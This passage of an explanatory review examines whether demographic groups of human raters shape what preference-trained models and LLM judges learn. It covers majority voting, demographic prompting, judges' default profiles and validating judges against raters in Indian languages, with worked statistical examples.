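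For each comparison, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and trained a separate model on each set. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all "uncensored" versions with few built-in safety restrictions. GPT-4o mini then rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

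### The stricter raters' models scored better

The table shows the average differences across the seven base models, in points on a 0-to-100 scale. The paper's introduction gives them as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4. The ranges are approximate because they are calculated from the reported p-values.

| Ratings used in training | Quality measured | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal v. conservative | Emotional awareness | +4.9 | 1.2 to 8.6 |
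| White v. Black | Emotional awareness | +4.6 | 1.9 to 7.3 |
| Women's v. men's | Toxicity | −3.5 | −5.7 to −1.3 |

Black and conservative participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. These findings are compatible because DPO uses only which of two responses was rated higher. If a group rated every response one point higher, its preference pairs would be the same, so uniformly higher ratings have no effect on training.

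In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings did better. Women were stricter than men about toxicity, and liberal and White participants were stricter about emotional awareness. Generous raters may bunch their ratings near the top of the scale, leaving fewer clear differences to learn from. Alternatively, GPT-4o mini, the automated judge, may score emotional awareness more as White and liberal raters do. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores 85% of the time on average, but the paper doesn't describe the experts' backgrounds. Ali and colleagues also didn't ask Black or conservative participants to rate the trained models. These participants might have preferred the models trained on their own groups' ratings, in which case those models' lower scores would reflect the judge's standards.

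The models differed only in the quality that their raters had rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings and models trained on men's did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, and the models trained on emotional awareness ratings did not differ in toxicity. If one group had rated more carefully, its models would probably have done better on both qualities.

The ranges leave out an important source of uncertainty, which is the choice of participants. All seven base models were trained on ratings from the same people, so their agreement suggests that the result would hold for an eighth base model, but not that it would hold for a different 138 Black participants. The researchers could have estimated this uncertainty by training models on random halves of one group's ratings. A test of inheritance needs that baseline.

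### How a majority vote erases a minority

Ali and colleagues also kept the whole pool of raters and varied how they handled disagreement. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| What the model learned from | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| The average rating of each response | 22.9 |
| The most common rating of each response | 15.8 |
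| One rater's rating of each response | 14.6 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for majority voting. That 8.4-point gap is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than an agree-or-disagree scale, a gap of 4.4 points. The training method mattered even more. When the researchers trained for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, but GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reduced it by only 2.0.

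Majority voting can remove a group's view from the labels even when the pool of raters is balanced. Suppose four groups each supply a quarter of the raters, and a joke insults everyone in one group and nobody in the other three. With many raters, the vote is 75% to 25%, so the majority label is always "not insulting" and the insulted group has no influence on it. With three randomly chosen raters per joke, the insulted group sometimes holds at least two of the three places, and the label is "insulting" about 16% of the time, still well below the group's 25% share of raters. A model trained on every vote would instead learn that a rater has a 25% chance of finding such a joke insulting.

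Majority voting works especially badly with three raters and a five-point scale, because all three may give different answers. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did barely better than using one rater. Jha found a similar problem when comparing experts with crowdworkers. The two experts on each item disagreed half the time, so the "expert majority" often depended on a tie-breaking rule. The share of items on which experts and crowdworkers appeared to pick opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

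Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it gives the model about three times as many labels as majority voting. The amount of data can't explain the whole advantage, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did nearly as well. If one rater in three objects, the average changes but the majority label may not. The very poor result for unanimous ratings is less surprising, because only about 15% of the responses qualified. The agree-or-disagree scale also had less data because the researchers dropped the neutral ratings.

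The experiment measured toxicity as judged by GPT-4o mini. A model can become less toxic by that measure without getting closer to what a particular minority wants, so these results don't show that the trained models preserved minority views.

### What changed along with the raters

In a clean test of inheritance, both groups would rate the same items. In this study, the groups rated responses from the same collection, but not always the same ones. Each response had about three raters, so most were probably rated by both women and men. The overlap was smaller in the other two comparisons because there were fewer conservative and Black participants. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality for a collection of 1,761 responses. If responses were assigned at random, only about a third of those in the Black raters' training set would also have appeared in a White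 set of the same size. Some of the 4.6-point difference could therefore come from differences between the responses each group rated.

The groups may also have differed by country. Most of the Black participants were probably American, while the White group must have included many Germans, who read translated responses. The regression adjusted for country, but the paper doesn't mention matching the training sets by country.

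People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and across groups it ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from women who disagree with each other, and a different sample of women could have produced a different model.

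The gender difference may not extend to other topics. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) examined ratings of 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Women rated the comments as slightly less toxic than men did, the opposite of what Ali and colleagues found for AI responses about gender.

### Judges trained on separate groups

Earlier experiments trained models that are more like automated judges because they score text, but the text was mostly people's online comments instead of AI outputs. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, came close to a clean test. They had three pools of American raters score the same 25,500 news comments, with five raters from each pool per comment. One pool consisted of African Americans, one of LGBTQ people, and the control pool of people who were neither. The researchers then trained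 a separate toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings, starting from the same base model.

The classifiers gave some comments noticeably different toxicity scores. One comment supported LGBT rights and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The classifier trained on the control pool scored it 0.52, while the one trained on the LGBTQ pool scored it 0.12. The researchers chose such examples because the gaps were large, so the examples don't show the typical difference.

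Which classifier performed best depended on the test. The researchers measured how often each one rated a toxic comment above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. On HateCheck, a standard set of test cases, the LGBTQ pool's classifier scored 79%, the control pool's 75% and the African American pool's 71%. On another set of news comments, the order was reversed, with the African American pool's classifier at 91%, the control pool's at 90% and the LGBTQ pool's at 87%. Other people had labelled both tests, so the results don't show whether each classifier agreed best with its own pool. The differences may also be partly due to chance, but it is unclear how much, because the researchers reported only one classifier per pool and no comparison between random halves.

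Binns and colleagues trained ten classifiers on men's ratings of the Wikipedia comments and ten on women's, then tested them against each group's labels. Among comments that men had labelled toxic, the men's classifiers caught 46% and the women's 47%. Among comments that women had labelled toxic, the figures were 42% and 43%. The results depended more on whose labels were used for testing (a difference of four points) than on whose ratings were used for training (one point).

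Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, also found no consistent advantage in training a classifier on answers from the group whose answers it predicts. Their raters read pairs of similar comments about different social groups and decided whether a moderator should treat the two alike. With both kinds of answer weighted equally, a classifier trained on men's answers predicted women's answers with 62.7% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for one trained on women's answers. For people aged 38 and over, accuracy was 62.9% when the classifier was trained on younger people's answers and 59.1% when it was trained on their own group's.

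These results are weaker evidence against inheritance than they appear. The classifiers did not do much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they may have been too crude to pick up fine differences in taste. The labels were also people's guesses about what the average American would think. If everyone is trying to describe the same imaginary person, their own views will affect their answers less.

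Lerner and colleagues found that training on every answer was more accurate than training on majority votes, which supports the similar finding by Ali and colleagues. They also had classifiers trained on different groups vote on each pair. For eight of nine broad groups, this vote was more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone. Giving each group equal weight may have helped, but combining several models often improves accuracy anyway.

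*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model on PRISM ratings from each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, and tested each model on new people from the same country. Average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.1% when training started from an OpenAssistant reward model, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% when it started from a stronger model, Tülu 3.

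The improvement might not come from national tastes. PRISM's conversations may have differed from those the OpenAssistant model was trained on, in which case ratings from any country would have helped. The main results don't include a test of whether Chile's reward model predicts Chileans' choices better than Mexico's does, which would help separate the two explanations. Participants in different countries also rated different items, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation, as Jha points out.

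Oh and colleagues also proposed a training method that gives a choice less weight the further the original reward model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one. If the gap is 2 points, the choice counts for only e^−2, or 14%, of a normal one. They argue that such choices are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. That may be true, but the method also gives the least weight to the choices on which a country differs most from the mainstream, a drawback it shares with majority voting.

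There is therefore reasonably good evidence that changing the raters changes what a model learns, but much weaker evidence that a judge trained on one group's ratings agrees more with that group. The models that Ali and colleagues trained could help settle the second point, because DPO gives each of them an implicit reward. Researchers could calculate which of two new responses to the same prompt gets the higher reward from each model, then check whether the model trained on women's ratings matches women's preferences more often than the model trained on men's ratings does.

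## Judges prompted to rate as a member of a demographic group

Training a separate judge for each group takes thousands of ratings from every group. Demographic prompting would need much less data if it worked, because a developer could tell one judge to answer as a Black woman or a 60-year-old man would. Elle found that it did little to improve reward models, but that result may not apply to prompted judges, which, unlike those models, are designed to follow instructions.

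Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this kind of prompting on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, each on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education. They dropped groups with too few raters, including Hispanic and non-binary people.

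The 23 models include 11 pairs, each with a base version trained only to continue text and an instruction-tuned version trained further to follow requests.

### Measuring how close a judge is to a group

The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers, then compared these probabilities with the shares of a group's raters who chose each answer. They used Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the same measure of how much must move, and how far, that Elle used for survey answers with a natural order. It is easiest to calculate from running totals:

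EMD = Σ |model's running total − group's running total|, over the first four answers

similarity = 1 − EMD / 4

A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the model and the group chose opposite ends of the scale.

In one example, four men rated a comment that criticised religious politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer as a man, rated the same comment.

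| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, answering as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Men's running total | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama's running total | 12% | 58% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 35 points, so the EMD is 0.35 and the similarity is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. Without the instruction to answer as a man, the similarity was 0.76, because Llama put most of its probability on 4.

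Of four women who rated the same comment, two chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Their average was the same as the men's, so comparing averages would have missed the difference between the groups. When Llama was prompted to answer as a woman, its similarity to the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. It put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which did not reflect the spread in the women's ratings.

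### The default profile

When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White raters and raters with a college degree. Their similarity to men's and women's ratings differed by less than 0.01 on average. Most base versions were closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned versions were closest to the youngest.

The average gap between models' similarity to White raters and their similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base versions and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36% of a model's probability one step further from Black raters' answers.

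At first sight, this is evidence against blaming the people who supply ratings for preference training. The gap already exists in base versions, which have not had that training, and it appears to shrink during instruction tuning, when developers often use human ratings.

However, most of the gap in the base versions is a by-product of how many people rated each text. Many texts in the study had only one Black or Asian rater. Suppose half of Black raters and half of White raters would give a comment a 2, and the rest would give it a 3. A judge that gives each answer a 50% probability has a similarity of 1 to a large group of these raters. If a group has only one rater, that person must choose 2 or 3, and the similarity is 0.875. The resulting gap is 0.125, even though the two groups have the same opinions.

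A judge that put all its probability on 2 would average 0.875 against both groups, so the problem mainly affects judges that spread their probability widely. The base versions spread theirs far more than the instruction-tuned ones. When Occhipinti and colleagues used one randomly chosen rater per group for each text, the gaps in the base versions shrank substantially and a few reversed. The gaps in the instruction-tuned versions also shrank, but all of them remained closer to White raters.

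The apparent narrowing from 0.089 to 0.047 is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning reduced the bias. Most base versions still leaned towards White raters after the correction, so some of the leaning probably predates preference training. But human raters may have added to it later. Instruction tuning can combine written examples, human ratings and other models' output, and the study did not vary who supplied any of them.

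Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, largely avoided the problem of unequal rater numbers by comparing each model's rating with one person's rating at a time. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by 0.19 to 0.22 points for offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 points for politeness. Divided by four to match the similarity scale, these gaps are about 0.04 to 0.06, close to the 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. They also found no significant gender difference. But they used the same offensiveness and politeness data, so their study is not independent evidence about how people differ.

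Part of the default profile may also have a simpler explanation. White people supplied most of the ratings, so the pool's average is close to theirs. On a scale from 0 to 1, White raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.018 below the pool's, and Black raters' was 0.052 above it. A judge whose average matched the pool's would therefore be closer to White raters' average than to Black raters', even if it had no particular leaning towards White people.

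### What happened when the prompt named a group

Adding a demographic profile to the prompt improved 10 of the 11 base models, and their average similarity rose by 0.014. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged, and the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a White person or a man brought their ratings slightly closer to those of White or male raters, but telling them to answer as a woman, an Asian person or a Black person moved their ratings further from those groups. The largest loss in similarity for a single trait was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. No racial minority or female profile lost similarity on politeness. In the base versions of the models, naming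 a group increased similarity for every group on average.

The table shows how far each group's actual offensiveness ratings were from the pool's average, and how much instruction-tuned models' ratings changed when the prompt named that group. Both use the 0-to-1 rating scale.

| Group named | Group's real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
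| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Occhipinti and colleagues argue that the models relied on stereotypes of who takes offence. The result for women supports this, because women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models raised their ratings by 0.039 when prompted to rate as women.

The result for Black raters is harder to interpret. The models moved in the right direction, although about 50% too far, and still became less similar to Black raters. This can happen if the models' ratings were too high to begin with. Black raters' average is 0.052 above the pool's, so a judge that starts 0.10 above the pool's average is 0.048 above theirs. If naming the group raises the judge's ratings by exactly 0.052, the judge ends up 0.10 above Black raters' average. Its error roughly doubles, even though it adjusted correctly for the group. A loss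 of similarity is bad for anyone using the judge, but it doesn't prove that the judge used a stereotype.

The same problem occurs in reverse with politeness ratings. The models' ratings started at 0.38 on average, while people's averaged 0.58, so almost any increase would have brought them closer to people's. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as an Asian person raised their ratings by 0.029, although Asian raters' average was 0.027 below the pool's.

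The pattern also does not divide neatly into help for majorities and harm for minorities. Naming people with a high school education helped, while naming people with a graduate degree hurt. The harm was more robust than the help. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model described its own identity, the instruction-tuned models became less similar to all 16 groups, while the base versions still improved for all 16.

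Even irrelevant details can change a judge's ratings. Schäfer and colleagues gave models a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour, and these sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic details did. The changes showed no consistent pattern across the invented details. A developer who sees a judge's ratings change after naming a group should therefore check that they moved closer to that group's real ratings.

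### Why other studies found different defaults

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They had three models label texts from four datasets for offensiveness, politeness or toxicity, and counted how often each label exactly matched a person's. They report agreement probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 seems to mean that a model agreed equally with the two groups being compared. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters in one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted whether a model would match a given person far better than that person's demographic group did.

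This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. The offensiveness and politeness ratings came from the same collection that Occhipinti and colleagues used, and both studies found models closer to White raters on them. Exact agreement is also a cruder measure, because a judge that answers 4 is counted as equally wrong whether the person chose 3 or 1. Brown and colleagues put all non-White raters into one group. On politeness, Black raters averaged 0.028 above the pool and Asian raters 0.027 below it, so merging them could hide both differences.

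The toxicity dataset with the opposite result used volunteers from an opt-in website, most of them not White. Across the four datasets, the models tended to agree more with whichever racial or gender group was larger, possibly because their training text included public datasets with their majority labels.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, found the opposite pattern. They profiled four small models on four datasets and compared the profiles with people who had rated offensive messages. On three of the datasets, the models were least like men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group of raters. The researchers suspect the models' pretraining text is responsible. But the findings were almost identical for every model and dataset, so the results may depend more on how the method describes the raters than on the models.

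Studies of other kinds of judgment found that models matched different groups by default. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people recruited through Prolific to estimate 25 quantities that matter in law, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and half gave the ideal amount. The models' answers were closer to those of people who were White, male, 45 or older, or had at least a bachelor's degree.

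These differences were small. If one set of answers were drawn at random from each of two groups, the favoured group's set would be closer to the model's about 53% of the time for gender and 57% for education. The differences were statistically significant, but the researchers tested them on thousands of simulated sets of answers drawn from a few hundred real people. The human groups differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

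*AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models with 438 people who had rated photographs. When judging overall appeal, 17 of the models were closest to women, 17 to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 to people with a university education. When identifying the emotion an image evoked, 17 models were closer to women if the prompt didn't name a gender, but 17 were closer to men if it did.

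| Study | Race | Gender | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occhipinti and colleagues (three text tasks) | White | No gap | Depends on the model | College degree |
| Schäfer and colleagues (offensiveness and politeness) | White rather than Black | No gap | Younger, on offensiveness only | At least high school, on politeness only |
| Brown and colleagues (four text datasets) | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset | Not tested | Depends on the dataset |
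| Patel and colleagues (legal reasonableness) | White | Men | 45 or older | Bachelor's degree or higher |
| Li and colleagues (appeal of photographs) | Not tested | Women | 22–25 | University |

The first three rows share data, so they are not independent findings about race. Some of the apparent conflict about age comes from the choice of groups. The oldest people in the image study were 40, which would put them in the legal study's younger group.

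The task probably also affects which education group a model is closest to by default. Occhipinti and colleagues used the same models and measure throughout. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a college degree when rating the politeness of emails, but nine were closest to people with a high school education or less when rating the offensiveness of comments. Different people rated the emails and the comments, however, so the difference could come from the raters instead of the task.

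Researchers could apply exact agreement and EMD to the same models, ratings and groups to find out how much the results depend on the measure. They would need the same people to rate several kinds of item to separate the effect of the task from that of the raters. For now, researchers have no good basis for assigning one default profile to language models in general, so a developer would have to measure it for each judge and task.

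### What a demographic label reveals about one person

Group averages can truly differ even when group membership explains little of how individuals rate. Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.07 higher than White raters' on the scale from 0 to 1, or 0.28 points on the five-point scale. If the two groups were the same size and ratings within each had a standard deviation of 1 point, a rater's race would account for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Schäfer and colleagues likewise found that demographic traits explained little of the distance between models' and people's ratings.

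A judge might do better if it learned from examples how demographics relate to ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled the collection that Occhipinti and colleagues took their ratings from, and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict individual ratings on five tasks. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a unique ID for the rater.

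Demographic details somewhat improved predictions of how raters in the training data would rate new texts. The raters' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the numbers brought no substantial further gain. Neither kind of information helped appreciably for people absent from the training data.

The researchers then found that demographics had seemed useful mainly because of people with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, and the model can learn his personal habits. For people who shared a common combination of traits, demographics gave little or no consistent benefit. A test with only raters the model had already seen would have made it look as though the model had learned how demographic groups rate.

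### Learning from one person's past ratings

An alternative is to give a judge examples of a particular person's ratings and leave out the demographic label. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator made 100 judgments for each quality they assessed, for a total of 4,200.

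For each person and quality, the researchers set aside 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. The judge first predicted whether the person would have a preference or call the answers equal. If it predicted a preference, it then predicted which answer the person would choose. At each step, it received one, two, four or eight of that person's past judgments.

In the best case, this raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points over the same model without examples. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information for each quality. They also drew the examples only once for each combination, so different examples might have given a different result.

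Annotators' explanations of their choices improved the judge's predictions most. After finishing the task, the annotators watched replays of their work and talked through their reasons, and the judge received the transcripts. Records of their clicks and reading times were easier to collect but often made the predictions worse.

The method needs much more data from each rater than a demographic label. The judge saw at most eight examples at a time, but the researchers needed a larger collection to choose from so that they could balance preferences and ties. At 40 judgments each, a pool of 500 people would have to supply 20,000 judgments, and they would also have to explain them to get the best results. The method also can't predict the ratings of someone who has never rated anything.

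Simulating individuals would not remove sampling bias either, because people missing from the original pool would still be missing. The predictions were also less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with the consensus, so simulated votes would be least reliable for the people whose views an average judge already misses.

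## Checking judges against raters in eight Indian languages

Developers usually check a judge against human ratings, but where these are scarce, they may instead check whether several judges agree with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agreement is a reliable substitute for human ratings. Judges could agree because they all recognise good answers or because they all make the same mistakes, and the level of agreement can be the same in both cases.

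### Two pools of raters

The ratings came from two earlier projects, which both hired native speakers through Karya, an Indian company that pays people for data work.

In the first project, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) asked five Indian health organisations what people want to know from a chatbot. Karya's workers then wrote 810 questions, and three language models answered each one. Twenty-three workers rated the answers, including 12 who had also written questions.

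Hamna and colleagues describe their workers as representative end users. They give demographics for 15 people, apparently the question writers. All 15 were aged 19 to 36 and regularly used chatbots, 11 were women, and 14 had reached university. But the questions cover chronic illness and care for elderly relatives, and many of the health organisations work with poor or rural communities. Young, educated chatbot users may not want the same things from an answer as the people those organisations serve.

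Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) ran the second project, reported in *PARIKSHA*. Native speakers wrote separate questions for each language, including some about local culture, and three Karya workers rated each answer on a smartphone. Karya recruits in every Indian state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities, so this pool may have been broader. Nobody can check this, because Watts and colleagues recorded nothing about the raters' backgrounds except that they were native speakers.

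| | Community health | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Community health | Health and wellness, finance, everyday life |
| Languages | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam | The same three plus Bengali, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu |
| Answers | 2,430 | 1,182 |
| Qualities rated | Clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness | Task quality, linguistic acceptability, hallucinations |
| Human scores for each quality | One per answer | Three per answer |
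| Judges | 14 models and 27 modified versions | Five models |

Four of the five models in the last column also judged the health answers, so there were 42 judges in all. The main findings depend on the cultural questions, where several people rated each answer but there were only five judges. One of the five was GPT-4, which is now very old.

### Scores as directions

Mukherjee and colleagues treat each judge's scores as a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction, and measure its angle to the vector of human scores. Suppose a person and a judge each score four answers from 0 to 2.

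| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge, with scores spread out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting each row's average gives (−1, −1, 1, 1) for the person and (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75) for the judge. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = sum of the products / (length of one list × length of the other) = 1 / (2 × 0.87) ≈ 0.58

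so θ is about 55°. This cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. An angle of 0° means a perfect correlation, and 90° means none.

Spread and direction are separate problems. In the last row, the judge's scores are twice as spread out, but the angle is still 55° because the judge still fails to separate answer 3 from the first two. A judge that scored the answers 1, 1, 2 and 2 would use only half the person's range but have an angle of 0°.

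Effective rank is the number of independent patterns needed to account for 95% of the variation in a judge's scores across several qualities. If a judge always gives an answer the same score for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, one number determines all four and the effective rank is 1. The human scores had the highest possible rank in both projects, while 11 of the 14 unmodified health judges had a rank of 3 or less. Random scores would also have the highest rank, so these results don't show that people notice more than the judges do. Rank also did not predict how well the health judges matched people.

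The choice of human reference scores matters more. Suppose each rater's score combines an opinion that all raters share with an equally large individual error. Any two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.5, but one rater's scores have a correlation of 0.61 with the average of three others, because averaging cancels some of the error. A judge as good as one rater would therefore look better than a person if researchers compared it with a three-person average but compared individual raters only with each other.

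Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by setting one rater aside and averaging the other two. They compare both the judge and the held-out rater with that average, then repeat this for each rater. In the example, both would get 0.58. The correction also changes a real result. On task quality, the judges' correlation with the three-person average was 0.519, which seems better than the 0.474 between people, but their correlation with individual raters was only 0.418.

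### Agreeing with each other but not with people

The table shows average correlations between pairs of individual raters or judges on the cultural questions.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

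On the first two qualities, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. If judges and people had been assessing the same thing and differed only through random errors, the correlation between a judge and a person would have been about

√(judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation)

For linguistic acceptability, that is 0.36, far above the actual 0.21. The judges must therefore have shared something that the human raters did not. A developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have missed this.

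Most of the gap closed on task quality, the only measure the researchers class as objective, meaning that it has a verifiable answer. That classification is debatable, because they class hallucinations as subjective, though whether an answer contains invented facts should also be verifiable. Watts and colleagues report that some raters found the concept of a hallucination tricky and that checking for one meant searching online. The important factor may be whether raters can check an answer in practice, rather than whether a correct answer exists.

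The gap also varied by language. Averaged over the three qualities, the correlation between judges exceeded the correlation between judges and people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. Each language had 60 to 300 answers, so some of that variation is probably chance.

On the health questions, the unmodified judges had an average correlation of 0.18 with each other and 0.09 with the human scores. Each answer had only one human score, so it is impossible to tell how well people agreed. By the formula above, random error alone would explain the low correlation with human scores only if the correlation between two people was about 0.05. That seems unlikely, but the raters said that accuracy was hard to assess. In one example the researchers chose, a parent asked which hospital department should stitch a child's cut forehead. The researchers report that the judges focused on medical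 completeness, while people also cared whether a family could reach and afford the treatment.

### Adding judges or training them

Some developers average several judges' scores, hoping that individual errors will cancel out. The table shows the average angle to the two-person reference on the cultural questions, where smaller is better. The researchers extrapolated the third column from panels of one to five judges.

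| Quality | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges like these | One held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

Panels helped on all three qualities, but each extra judge helped less than the one before. Averaging removes the errors peculiar to each judge but keeps the errors they share. Adding similar judges therefore doesn't correct their shared errors, just as recruiting more people from a skewed pool doesn't correct the skew.

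On hallucinations, the extrapolated panel falls short of one person by less than a degree, which is too small a gap to claim firmly that no panel could match a person. The comparison also favors the judges because it sets a whole panel against one person. If more people agreed with each other as much as these three did, averaging five of them would bring the angle down to about 51° on both hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, compared with 65.5° and 67.6°, respectively, for five judges.

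The researchers also tried to improve three open models on the health questions. They trained the models on 5,683 human scores from the same health project and added preference training on people's choices between answers. Together, these methods raised the spread of the models' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it. The angle between the models' scores and the human scores stayed between 87° and 88°, so the models used more of the scale, but their rankings of the answers did not get much closer to people's rankings.

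That angle exaggerates the failure because it measures the worst-matched pattern across the four qualities. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.08 to 0.13, so training did bring the scores slightly closer to the human ones. One model reached 0.18 when its prompt included human-rated examples, both with and without training.

This project would be a poor place to look for bias inherited from raters. Although the training and test ratings came from the same source, the judge barely learned the raters' preferences, so it could have picked up little of their bias.

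### Eleven annotators, thirteen, or one

Many judges are checked on a much smaller scale. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted judge to grade voice assistants that take part in conversations between several people. In validation, the judge agreed with 82.6% of 869 pass-or-fail labels from 11 people on Prolific.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

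κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passed 60.2% of the items and the human raters passed 61.9%. If both had passed items at random at those rates, they would have agreed 52.4% of the time (0.602 × 0.619 + 0.398 × 0.381). They actually agreed 82.6% of the time, so kappa is (0.826 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524), or 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

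Kappa between two people was 0.56, so Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. That description is fair if the additional annotator resembles the first 11. In the main text, Xiong and colleagues report little about those 11 beyond where they were recruited. Three Prolific workers supplied the human standard for another test, of how well listeners pick out speech behind other voices. This ability tends to decline with age, so three people are a very weak basis for that standard.

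Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026), in *AVENUE*, validated a judge of edited video and sound with 13 annotators, whom the main text doesn't describe. When comparing pairs, the judge agreed with people 67.0% of the time, and people agreed with each other 71.1% of the time. The gap was much wider on Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings match (0.353 between the judge and people, 0.546 between people). A rival judge did slightly worse on pairs (66.2%) but better on rankings (0.440). Which judge looks better therefore depends on the measure, and the results might also differ with 13 other annotators.

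High agreement with a narrow group can hide poor agreement with everyone else. Suppose a judge agrees with 90% of group A's verdicts and 60% of group B's, and the judge and every annotator each pass half of the items. Kappa is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If 10 of 11 annotators come from A and all rate equally often, the overall kappa is about 0.75, which looks excellent. In a population split equally between the groups, the overall kappa would be 0.5.

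Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for which raters took part. Even if researchers choose 11 people at random, there is a 31% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up a tenth of the population. If only one does, researchers can't separate the group's views from that person's habits.

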